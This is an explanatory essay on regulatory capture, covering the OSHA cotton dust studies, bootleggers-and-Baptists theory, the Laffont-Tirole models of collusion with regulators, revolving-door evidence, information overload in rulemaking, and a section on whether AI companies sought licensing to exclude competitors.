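### Did cotton mills profit from clean air?

In 1978 the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. The Supreme Court upheld the standard in 1981. Complying was expensive, so the standard became a test of whether firms could profit from a costly rule.

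*A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) used share prices to argue that a costly rule can profit the firms that must obey it. *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) describes the test as covering fourteen textile firms over twelve months around 1980, when the cotton dust standard took effect. The firms' shares did better than the wider market would predict. Maloney and McCormick also reported that copper, lead and zinc smelting companies gained after a 1973 court ruling against letting air quality deteriorate in clean areas, which made new smelters harder to build.

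Four years later, Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined daily share prices around seventeen events in the rule's history. No single event had a clear effect, but together the events suggested that investors expected the industry to lose or, at best, to break even. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value, and larger firms had no advantage.

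The second study is more convincing because it followed the rule through many stages, whereas a year of monthly returns can reflect anything else that affected the textile industry that year. But both studies depend on investors' forecasts. *Anticipated versus Realized Benefits* compared such forecasts with what individual firms later received under a change in American trade law, and found that share prices had been a poor guide to the benefits.

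Feroz and colleagues judged textile and clothing firms from 1974 to 1991 by what they earned relative to the resources they used, rather than by share prices. The firms that survived became more efficient after 1981, and large firms did better than small ones. This fits the theory, but the study had no comparison group of unregulated firms, and weak firms were also closing under pressure from imports. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*, a defence of the rule, acknowledges that some old mills closed because their equipment was the dustiest, but argues that foreign competition would probably have closed them anyway.

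### Northern factories and southern competitors

Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, studied American manufacturing as a whole. They distinguished two ways a rule can favour some firms. Compliance may cost one firm more than another even if inspectors treat them alike, or inspectors may be stricter with one of them.

Unionized factories were often safer than nonunion ones before OSHA existed, so its rules forced nonunion competitors to catch up. Compliance should have been harder for factories in the Northeast and Midwest, which were older than those in the South and West. But OSHA inspected southern industries more intensively, and pollution law set tougher standards for new plants and for areas with clean air.

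Bartel and Thomas compared industries from 1974 to 1978, using OSHA fines and spending on pollution control to measure how heavily each was regulated. The table shows what their estimates imply when regulation increases. Each row after the first changes one characteristic and holds the other two at their averages.

| Type of industry | Workers' pay | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| Average in all three respects | Rises | Falls |
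| Very small plants | Falls | Falls |
| Largest plants | Rises | Falls |
| No union coverage | Falls | Falls |
| Highest union coverage | Rises | Rises |
| No jobs in the Northeast or Midwest | Falls | Falls |
| Nearly all jobs in the Northeast or Midwest | Rises | Rises |

Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionized northern firms were gaining at the expense of small, nonunion southern ones. The evidence on pay supports this much better than the evidence on profits. Plant size had only a weak effect on returns, the effect faded above about 205 workers, and the industries with the largest plants still lost. Bartel and Thomas suggested that workers had taken most of the gains as higher wages, but admitted that their profit data were poor.

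The study compares industries, so it can't show directly that a large firm gained from a small competitor's losses. Bartel and Thomas also didn't test whether the rules' benefits to health and the environment outweighed their costs, and they conceded that their case for calling the rules predatory was incomplete without such a test.

### Are small firms always hit harder?

Adler (1996), in *Rent Seeking Behind the Green Curtain*, quotes a 1984 study in which the economist Peter Pashigian found that environmental law had reduced the number of plants in the affected industries and burdened small plants more than large ones. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, this is because small firms lack the legal and engineering staff of their larger competitors.

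Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is a more recent case. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the change in advertising persisted.

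Governments can also write rules that favour small firms. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, mention an American oil programme of the 1970s that gave small refiners easier access to price-controlled crude than large ones. According to Bartel and Thomas, OSHA's heavier enforcement against small firms had also largely disappeared by 1978.

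Exemptions can leave mid-sized firms worst off. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. A firm of that size is too big for many exemptions but too small to spread the cost as widely as a much larger firm can.

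A rule can also raise profits without driving out any small firms. European companies in polluting industries need permits to emit carbon dioxide, and the price of those permits collapsed in 2006. Bushnell, Chong and Mansur (2011), in *Profiting from Regulation*, found that shares in carbon-intensive industries fell, even though complying had become cheaper. The fall was largest for firms that sold mainly within the European Union. Investors evidently expected lower permit prices to reduce product prices by more than they reduced costs, which is Salop and Scheffman's condition in reverse. Share prices also reflected the lower value of the permits that firms held.

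### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations. Yandle expected to teach regulators about waste, but found that many of them already understood economics and that some companies feared the council would remove costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this fear by comparing such rules to laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close the competition for a day.

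Bootleggers and Baptists can support the same law without meeting or agreeing on anything else. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass it, while the bootleggers supply money. Yandle's later *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that bootleggers care mostly about the details of the law. They want the legal shops closed on Sundays but would not support a ban on drinking that day. They also benefit when Baptists watch for shops that break the law.

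Logging shows how large the gains can be. In the early 1990s, court rulings and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl put more than 5 million acres of federal forest off limits. Environmentalists had wanted the restrictions for the owl's sake. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared. The company earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81% more than a year earlier.

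The theory fits many cases, perhaps too many. Almost any rule has both sincere supporters and someone who profits, so finding both is no better proof of capture than finding only someone who profits. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a former official's account of several administrations, calls the pattern universal but says the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations.

### By-product or purpose?

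A rule can burden small firms more than large ones without being designed to. A dust filter or a safety test may cost a small factory nearly as much as a large one. If the dustiest mills are also the oldest and smallest, a good dust rule will cost them the most. *Cotton dust regulation*, an assessment of the OSHA standard, found that it had improved workers' health as expected and had cost much less than forecast, though still far more than the benefits seemed to be worth. If textile companies profited from the standard, that could have been an unintended effect of a rule meant to protect their workers.

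One way to tell the difference is to ask whether another design would have protected the public as well with less harm to competitors. In the testing example, the government could run one shared laboratory and charge $2 per unit sold. The large firm would pay the same $2 million, but its small competitors would pay $2 a unit instead of $20 and could stay in business. If the large firm fought for separate laboratories when a shared one would work as well, it probably wanted the unequal burden. If each product needs its own $2 million test, the unequal burden may be unavoidable.

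The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act fail this test. Before then, new coal-fired power plants had to keep sulphur dioxide emissions below 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat in the coal. Many did so by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. The amendments also required a percentage reduction in emissions, so even plants burning low-sulphur coal had to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke. Utilities then had much less reason to pay for western coal.

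According to Adler, high-sulphur coal producers in the East gave up fighting pollution limits and campaigned for compulsory scrubbers instead. They and the miners' union won a provision, passed in the Senate by 45 votes to 44, that let officials order plants to burn local coal to save mining jobs. Because the scrubber rule applied only to new plants, utilities kept older, dirtier plants running longer, and sulphur emissions rose in some regions.

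The scrubber case is better evidence of capture than a rise in share prices. The producers pressed specifically for scrubbers, although a cheaper way to cut pollution already existed, and requiring them made the air worse in some places. Many environmental groups also supported the scrubbers, so the producers may not have decided the outcome, but the unequal burden was clearly more than a by-product.

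### Do AI companies want to be licensed?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability. Critics soon accused the leading companies of trying to keep out competitors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's AI research group, said that some large companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Meta also had a stake, since it released open-source models.

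The companies replied that the danger was real and that licensing need not affect small developers. OpenAI wrote, the month Altman testified, that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licences or audits. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's accusation and said discussion of how to regulate much more powerful systems had to start early.

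Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, whether a licence profits the largest developers depends heavily on the threshold above which developers need one. A licence that only the largest need raises their costs but not those of small competitors. It could still protect them from a company about to cross the threshold, which would have fewer customers over which to spread the fixed cost. But they would gain only if customers then paid more, which is unlikely if good models from exempt or foreign developers remain available. A licence that every developer needed, or one whose conditions no open-source project could meet, would suit the largest developers much better.

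A company's public position on a rule can be hard to interpret, as California's SB 1047 showed in 2024. The bill imposed safety duties, but not a licence, on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. The opposition doesn't refute Ng and LeCun, because the bill spared small competitors and we would expect large companies to dislike it. Anthropic's position is harder to explain as an attack on small firms, but a company that already tests its models carefully can gain when its large competitors have to do the same, just as unionized factories could gain from OSHA.

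By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI campaigned steadily for licensing, but it doesn't show what the company wanted in 2023.

The details of particular proposals would provide better evidence. Investigators would need to know how the cost of a licence varies with a developer's size, and whether the tests reduce a danger that smaller models also pose. Company records and early drafts would help show intent, as in any capture case. The companies' reaction to a cheaper design would be especially informative. If a public laboratory could test every model equally well and charge developers in proportion to their revenue, a company that wanted safety should accept it, while one that wanted protection from small competitors would have reason to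 insist on a large fixed cost.

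## How can a firm buy the silence of a regulator who knows more than the legislature?

To choose between separate testing laboratories and a shared one, a legislature has to know what each would cost. The firms usually know these costs much better than the legislature does, so it relies on an agency to find them out. But an agency that discovers something a firm wants hidden may not report it, and the firm may be willing to pay for its silence.

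In the theory of the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, an industry can capture regulation because the legislature depends on what the agency chooses to report. Peltzman's model leaves out this dependence, because the politician in it already knows how any price will affect profits and consumers.

### A supervisor who can keep quiet

The theory began with *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a paper about organizations in general that appeared in a journal the following year. In one example, a factory owner employs a worker to make parts and an engineer to check them. The engineer tests a sample and reports how many parts are faulty, but can leave some out of the report.

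If the engineer and the worker can't make private deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But if the engineer and the worker can make private deals, an engineer on a fixed salary loses nothing by hiding a faulty part, so a small favour from the worker is enough to buy silence. In this example, the owner sees only that the parts have arrived, and would do better not to hire an engineer at all.

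Such favours are rarely cash, because cash is easy to trace. Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state organizations usually sided with their workers. In return, the workers kept the workshop calm and blamed higher management when things went wrong.

### How much must the legislature pay for the truth?

Laffont and Tirole applied this reasoning to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). In their model, a monopoly replaces the worker, an agency replaces the engineer, and Congress replaces the owner. The monopoly knows whether its technology is efficient. The agency sometimes finds this out too, and can then either prove it to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it can't forge evidence.

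A firm with low costs gains when Congress doesn't know what its costs are. Congress has to allow for the possibility that they are high, so the firm can claim high costs and keep the difference. Economists call this income an information rent. The firm would lose it if Congress saw proof of the true cost, so the rent is also the firm's stake, the amount it gains if the regulator hides the information.

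Influencing an official usually involves some waste. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, and an expensive dinner is worth less to the official than the firm pays for it. The cost of influence, θ, measures this waste. Giving an official a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + θ).

Suppose Congress pays the agency a reward, *s*, for proving that costs are low. To keep the agency quiet, the firm has to offer it at least as much as it would lose by staying silent. This costs the firm (1 + θ) × *s*, so the firm has nothing to gain from a bribe if

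(1 + θ) × *s* ≥ stake

Rules and rewards that meet this condition are collusion-proof. If θ is 1 and the stake is $10 million, a reward of $5 million is enough. The reward can be smaller than the stake because Congress can pay the agency openly, while the firm has to pay it in ways that waste some of the money.

Laffont and Tirole proved that, in their model, no scheme serves Congress better than a collusion-proof one. Under such a scheme, no one pays bribes, but the possibility of bribery still affects the rules. An investigator who finds no corrupt payments therefore can't conclude that the threat of capture had no effect.

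### A numerical example

*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) gives a simpler version in which the firm can't change its costs. Suppose a monopoly's cost per unit is either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and customers buy 10 − *p* units at price *p*. If the cost is 2, the regulator discovers and proves it half the time. If the cost is 4, the regulator finds nothing. The cost of influence, θ, is 1.

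The legislature can tax or subsidize the firm and cares only about the public, so it counts any rent that goes to the firm or the regulator as a loss. When it has proof that the cost is 2, it sets the price at 2 and the firm earns no rent.

When the regulator reports nothing, the legislature lets the firm either admit to a low cost and charge 2, or claim a high cost and charge more. In the second case, the firm pays a tax equal to the profit that a true high-cost firm would make. Suppose the high-cost price is 5. A true high-cost firm sells 5 units, makes a profit of 1 on each, and pays the whole 5 in tax. A low-cost firm making the same claim would earn 3 on each unit, or 15 in total, and keep 10 after tax. It will admit to its low cost only if the legislature gives it a subsidy of 10.

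The rent is 2 × (10 − high-cost price), because a low-cost firm saves 2 on every unit it would sell at that price. Raising that price reduces sales and therefore the rent. But if the firm's cost really is 4, a price above 4 causes a deadweight loss, because customers buy too little.

The table shows how the legislature balances these losses. The last two columns give the public's average loss, compared with how it would fare if the legislature always knew the firm's cost.

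| High-cost price | Low-cost firm's rent (the stake) | Reward needed to prevent a bribe | Average loss if the regulator is honest | Average loss if the firm could bribe the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.75 | 4.00 |
| 5.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.81 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

With an honest regulator, the best price is 5. If the firm can bribe the regulator, the legislature also has to pay the reward whenever the regulator proves that costs are low, which happens a quarter of the time. This gives the legislature more reason to shrink the stake, so it raises the price to 5.5, which lowers the stake to 9 and the reward to 4.5.

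If the legislature offered no reward, the firm would always buy the regulator's silence. Without the regulator's information, the best high-cost price is 6 and the average loss is 5, so the reward is worth paying.

The result depends heavily on θ. If influence were more wasteful, with θ at 3, the price would be 5.25 and the reward less than 2.4. If influence involved no waste, the reward would have to equal the whole stake, and the public would do no better than with no regulator.

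### Why the threat of capture can hurt the firm

A low-cost firm that escapes detection keeps 10 if the regulator is honest, but only 9 if the legislature has to guard against bribes. The firm would therefore be better off if it could not influence the regulator. Customers of a high-cost firm also lose, because they pay 5.5 instead of 5. Only the regulator gains, because it earns the reward.

This result assumes that the legislature anticipates the bribe. If it wrongly trusted the regulator, set the price at 5 and offered no reward, a low-cost firm could keep almost the whole 10 even when the regulator had discovered that its costs were low. In this model, the firm profits from capture when the legislature underestimates it or can't respond.

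In this example, a researcher who saw the high-cost price rise from 5 to 5.5 might suspect that the firm had captured its regulator, even though the legislature raised the price to prevent capture.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the threat of capture also weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. Suppose an inefficient firm starts with a unit cost of 10 and an efficient one with 9, and managers must be paid *e*²/2 for the effort of cutting unit cost by *e*. If Congress wants the inefficient firm to reach 7, it has to pay the managers 4.5. An efficient firm could reach 7 with effort worth only 2 and keep the remaining 2.5 as rent. If Congress asks for 8 instead, the payment falls to 2 and the efficient firm's rent falls to 1.5.

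Congress can therefore shrink the stake by demanding less of a firm that may be inefficient. Contracts then move closer to cost-plus, where the government reimburses whatever the firm spends, so the firm has less reason to economize.

The same logic offers another explanation for cross-subsidies, which Peltzman attributed to the search for political support. Suppose one group of customers is slightly cheaper to serve than another, but only the firm and its customers know which. The more expensive group could pay the firm to misreport which group is cheaper. Laffont and Tirole show that, if the cost difference is small, Congress does best to require the same price for everyone, because nobody can then gain from the lie.

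### Which groups gain from ignorance?

In Peltzman's and Becker's models, pressure from one group offsets pressure from another. Laffont and Tirole found that two groups with different aims can both want the agency to stay silent, in which case their influence adds up.

Suppose production causes pollution, and the regulator in the numerical example could sometimes prove a high cost as well as a low one. If the regulator proved a high cost, the legislature would no longer have to worry about paying a rent to a low-cost firm, so it would set the price at 4. If the regulator said nothing, the price would be higher, and the firm would produce and pollute less. An environmental group would therefore want the regulator to hide evidence of a high cost.

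The legislature can reduce the group's stake by bringing these two prices closer together. It sets a price somewhat above 4 when the regulator proves that the firm's cost is high, and lowers the price when the regulator reports nothing. But each reduction of 1 in the no-report price adds 2 to the rent of a low-cost firm that has escaped detection. A stronger environmental lobby can therefore make the firm richer, although neither is trying to help the other.

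This result may not hold if the legislature can do without the firm. The legislature could then refuse to let a high-cost firm operate, and a low-cost firm would gain nothing by pretending to have high costs. Stronger lobbies make this option more attractive because they raise the cost of keeping the regulator honest. But in the original example, closing a high-cost firm would cost the public 9 on average, far more than the 3.94 the public loses under the best scheme.

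In Laffont and Tirole's model, even organized consumers have no power over the agency. They want more output at lower prices, which Congress can arrange only if it knows the firm's costs, so they have no reason to pay the agency to stay silent. Environmentalists are equally powerless if they want the firm to install more pollution-control equipment, because Congress requires more of it when it knows more about the firm's costs.

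Olson argued that consumers have little influence because they are hard to organize. Laffont and Tirole explain it differently, but their explanation depends on the assumption that an agency can help a group only by hiding information. Real agencies also write rules and decide whom to inspect, so organized consumers may have more influence than they do in the model.

### Who enforces a secret deal?

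The model assumes that the firm and the regulator keep their bargain, although no court would enforce it. A regulator who stays silent now in return for a favour later has to trust the firm.

Tirole suggested that trust grows when people deal with each other repeatedly. This could explain why many organizations move supervisors between jobs or hire outside consultants, who have less time to build that trust. It could also explain why they make officials follow rigid rules even when the officials know the rules don't suit the case, since an official with no discretion has few favors to offer.

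*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that deals with a series of regulators, each of whom serves only briefly. A secret bribe doesn't help the firm build a reputation for rewarding leniency, because later regulators never learn about it. But when the firm publicly hires a lenient regulator, the next one can see that leniency may lead to a job, so the firm may not need to make any explicit promise. It can also say that it hired the person for their expertise.

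The movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates is called the revolving door. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, it makes a firm's promises credible only if the firm is patient and deals with the agency often. Otherwise, the firm would do better to break its word once it has what it wanted.

Hiring a former regulator as a favour may also cost the firm less than a positive θ suggests. If the firm needs people who understand the rules anyway, the regulator's work may be worth most of the salary. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest that bribery is more common in developing countries, where officials face less monitoring, and that the revolving door is more common in richer countries, where bribes are riskier and firms last longer.

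### What if the agency can't prove the cost?

Because the agency is assumed to have proof of what it reports, it can conceal a low cost but can't invent one. It therefore can't extort money from an honest firm by threatening a false report.

*The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989), a companion paper with almost the same title, dropped this assumption. In this model, the agency announces whether the firm's fixed cost is high or low, and consumers can check the announcement only by paying for their own investigation. If they prove that the agency lied, a court corrects the price and the agency loses its pay.

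The paper also offers a reason why American regulators of electricity and telephone companies could not subsidize them. Without a subsidy, the firm has to recover its fixed cost from customers, so a false report raises their bills and gives them a reason to investigate. If the agency could subsidize the firm, taxpayers would pay for the false report, and they are too scattered to check it.

The restriction leads customers to buy less, because their bills include the fixed cost. Laffont and Tirole found that it can still be worthwhile if consumers can investigate cheaply and influence is wasteful enough.

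Paying the agency well can replace some of this outside scrutiny. With a stake of 9 and a θ of 1, consumers have to investigate half of the suspicious announcements to remove the temptation to lie if the agency's pay is 4.5, a quarter if its pay is 13.5, and all of them if it has no pay to lose.

### Can the legislature be trusted?

In their 1988 paper, Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress wants to serve the public, whereas in Stigler's theory legislators trade regulation for votes and money. Laffont and Tirole called their assumption an oversimplification and suggested that the "agency" in their model could stand for a real agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for the rest of Congress.

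This answers the objection if an industry has captured only a few legislators. If most depend on its money, they have no reason to reward an agency for exposing the industry's costs. The model then describes what an honest legislature would do, which is probably not what the actual one will do.

A benevolent legislature also has no reason to limit its own powers, because it would never abuse them. The 1989 paper therefore assumes that whoever makes regulatory decisions may side with the industry, and asks what restrictions a constitution should impose in advance. This brings the theory closer to politics as Stigler saw it, but the theory now assumes that the people who write the constitution, instead of the legislature, have good intentions.

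### Threats can make silence cheaper

A firm can also threaten the regulator. In the numerical example, the regulator gives up a reward of 4.5 by staying silent, so a bribe must be worth at least 4.5 to the regulator, which costs the firm 9. If the firm can also credibly threaten to harm the regulator by 3 for telling the truth, a bribe worth 1.5 is enough and costs the firm only 3. To prevent the deal by bringing the firm's cost back up to 9, the legislature would have to raise the reward to 7.5.

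Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model this combination of bribes and threats. The title means "silver or lead", the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. A threat that works is particularly cheap because nobody has to carry it out.

Threats can work without a bribe. In June 2002 a Colombian guerrilla group demanded that 463 of the country's mayors resign. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. In less violent settings, an interest group can use lawsuits or a smear campaign in the press.

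*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) shows that threats can lead even honest and able policymakers to choose bad policies. A test of capture that looks for corrupt officials may miss these cases, because an official who gives in to a threat may gain nothing from the decision, or even lose by it.

Threats can also change who becomes an official. In the 2006 model, people apply for public office if they expect it to be worth at least as much to them as a private job. Bribes alone make office more attractive, but threats make it less so, and the ablest candidates stay away. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore argue that where courts are weak, immunity from prosecution can reduce corruption because it protects officials from malicious lawsuits.

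### Do patent examiners favour future employers?

Laffont and Tirole listed several substitutes for bribes, including friendship, freedom from public criticism, and campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency. The best evidence is about the jobs regulators take later.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners leave after a few years to join law firms that file patent applications for inventors. According to Chicago Booth, where Wollmann teaches, the data cover more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications from 2001 to 2015.

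The office suits such a study because it assigns applications to examiners within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners are unlikely to have picked strong applications from firms they liked. Examiners also have considerable freedom, since their busy supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny. Each letter to an applicant names both the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows which examiner to credit for a favorable decision.

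Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners who later moved to a law firm had granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. The result held when they compared how the same examiner treated different firms, so it doesn't just reflect lenient examiners being more likely to leave.

An examiner might also favour a firm out of friendship, or because its applications were better. Several further results make these explanations less likely:

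- **Other possible employers.** Examiners granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer.
- **Hiring conditions.** The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions.
- **University towns.** Examiners often went on to work near their old university, and those who left had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the patent office had not.
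- **Quality.** Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job affects decisions, but it doesn't show that any law firm made a deal. The favouritism towards nearby firms suggests that examiners tried to please employers who had promised them nothing. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann add that law firms value an examiner's experience for its own sake and may not hire mainly to reward leniency. The study therefore supports the idea that jobs can replace bribes, but it doesn't establish that the firms intended this, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

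### Do banks reward strict regulators instead?

By contrast, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, compared American states and found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This is the opposite of what we would expect if regulators went easy on banks in return for jobs. More people also entered regulation when enforcement was intense.

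In the "schooling" explanation of the revolving door, people join an agency to learn complicated rules, then sell that knowledge to banks, which value it most when enforcement is strict. If so, the revolving door can attract capable people to regulation and needn't make them lenient.

The evidence for schooling is less direct than the evidence from patents, because it comes from counts of people changing jobs rather than from the decisions they made. Banks may respond to strict enforcement in a state by hiring more former regulators, yet still prefer those who were lenient towards them. The economist John Cochrane (2014) welcomed the study as a good first step but not a conclusive one, and noted that its authors were cautious about their results.

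Other studies are also mixed. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* found that financial companies' shares rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced they were hiring a former regulator. Investors may have expected favourable treatment, but they may equally have valued the person's expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. It found that those who later joined law firms had, if anything, been more aggressive, although those who stayed in Washington tended to be laxer.

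Both explanations can be right, because employers may want different things from a former official. A patent examiner can favour a future employer by granting one of its applications, and the firm will know. A bank may have more use for someone who knows how a strict regulator thinks.

Banning all regulators from later joining the firm would prevent some favouritism, but it would also make public service less attractive to people with valuable skills. De Chiara and Schwarz propose banning only those who had reported nothing against the firm. Regulators who report damaging evidence could still take a job there, so the firm could no longer use jobs to reward silence.

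Such a ban may lead a firm that can influence how safe its products are to invest less in safety, so that regulators find problems and remain free to join it. The ban may also lead firms to return to bribes where those are cheap, so a legislature that restricts later jobs has to watch for secret payments as well.

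## What happens when the industry supplies the evidence?

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency learns the truth about a firm and may hide it from the legislature. An honest agency can also decide wrongly, because much of what it knows about a product or factory comes from the company that owns it. Information capture is influence gained by controlling the technical evidence a regulator uses to make decisions, or by flooding the regulator with such evidence.

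A company can use evidence to influence an agency without the help of a corrupt official. It can withhold a damaging study. It can also select or shape evidence, for example by filing only its favourable studies, or by having its own staff write a paper that appears under the names of independent scientists. Or it can submit more material than anyone at the agency has time to read.

### When is scepticism enough?

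A regulator who knows that a company has evidence can draw conclusions from its silence. Suppose five companies each make a solvent. The solvents have harm scores from 1 to 5, and each company has a study that proves its solvent's score. The companies can keep their studies secret but can't forge them.

If the regulator assumes that the solvent of a company that publishes nothing has the average score of 3, the companies with scores of 1 and 2 will publish. The remaining three scores average 4, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The last two average 4.5, so the company with a 4 also publishes. The regulator can then conclude that the remaining solvent is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

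Unravelling stops early if a company might have an innocent reason for staying silent. Suppose there are five more solvents with the same range of scores, but nobody has tested them. Once the companies with proven scores of 1, 2 and 3 have published, the seven remaining solvents average about 3.4. The companies with proven scores of 4 and 5 now do better by staying silent, because the regulator can't distinguish their solvents from the untested ones.

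The same problem arises when a company chooses which studies to file. Suppose a product is harmful, but each study has a 20% chance of missing the harm. A company that runs ten studies can expect about two of them to find nothing, and it files only those two. Unless the regulator knows there were ten and asks about the other eight, it will find the two reassuring, since two studies would both miss a real harm only 4% of the time.

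Scepticism is much less useful against overload. Suppose the company files all 5,000 of its documents, and ten of them reveal a serious problem. If the staff have time to read 500 chosen at random, they will find one of the ten on average, with about a 35% chance of finding none. They may suspect that the file contains something damaging, but they don't know which documents to open. They also can't treat the size of the file as a sign of guilt, because an honest company with a complicated product would file a great deal too.

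### Why does the law reward volume?

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, legal scholar Wagner (2010) argues that American law encourages information overload. Wagner uses "information capture" in a narrow sense, to mean the excessive use of information to gain control over a rule.

An American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and "consider" everything it receives. A court may overturn the rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, and will often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency first. This gives companies good reason to raise every objection they can think of, in detail, and gives the agency good reason to answer each one at length and fill its own record with supporting material.

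Wagner calls the underlying problem "filter failure". Most writers have to be selective, or readers will give up. People who comment on a rule don't, because the agency isn't allowed to stop reading. Letters, meetings, formal comments and petitions for reconsideration can continue throughout the life of a rule.

The effort required also drives out other participants. An environmental group can't contribute much to a technical rule unless it understands the record, and it may struggle to interest donors or journalists in the details. As such groups drop out, fewer people are left to tell the agency which of the industry's arguments are weak, so a company can win by wearing down its opponents without persuading them.

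According to Wagner, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Its lawyers may file thousands of pages only because they fear losing the right to sue. That would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent, although the effect on the rule could be the same.

### Who took part in the air toxics rules?

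In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 rules in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution from particular industries. They used the index of each rule's public file to count contacts with interest groups, from the first work on the rule until after its publication. They also recorded the significant changes between the proposed and final versions.

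The imbalance was greatest before the agency proposed a rule, when it had no general duty to give every group equal access. Recorded contacts with industry outnumbered those with public interest groups by more than a hundred to one. Once the agency published a proposal, anyone could comment, but industry still supplied about four-fifths of the comments. Public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. Most of the significant changes the agency made in response to comments weakened the rules.

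These findings are hard to reconcile with more optimistic accounts of American rulemaking. The legal scholar Steven Croley, for example, had written in 2008 that few agency decisions with significant stakes completely escape public attention or participation.

However, the count of contacts probably overstates industry's influence, because it includes the agency's requests for emissions data, which aren't lobbying. The Clean Air Act ties many of these limits to what the cleanest existing plants already achieve, so the agency had to collect data from the plants before it could propose anything.

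Wagner and colleagues considered whether the agency had proposed very strict rules because it expected industry to push back. If so, some of the weakening of the rules may have just returned them to what the agency originally wanted. The study is strong evidence that participation was unequal, but weaker evidence that the volume of industry's comments caused the changes.

### A review written by the manufacturer

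In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Its listed authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. They concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people at typical levels of exposure.

Lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their cancers later uncovered thousands of internal Monsanto documents, many of which became public in 2017. In a February 2015 email quoted by California Insider, a Monsanto employee suggested that the company could produce a new review cheaply by writing it itself, and outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee said Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

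The journal took no action for another eight years. In July 2025, researchers who had studied the review's influence asked for its retraction. They said in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that they were the first to do so. The retraction notice is dated 28 November 2025.

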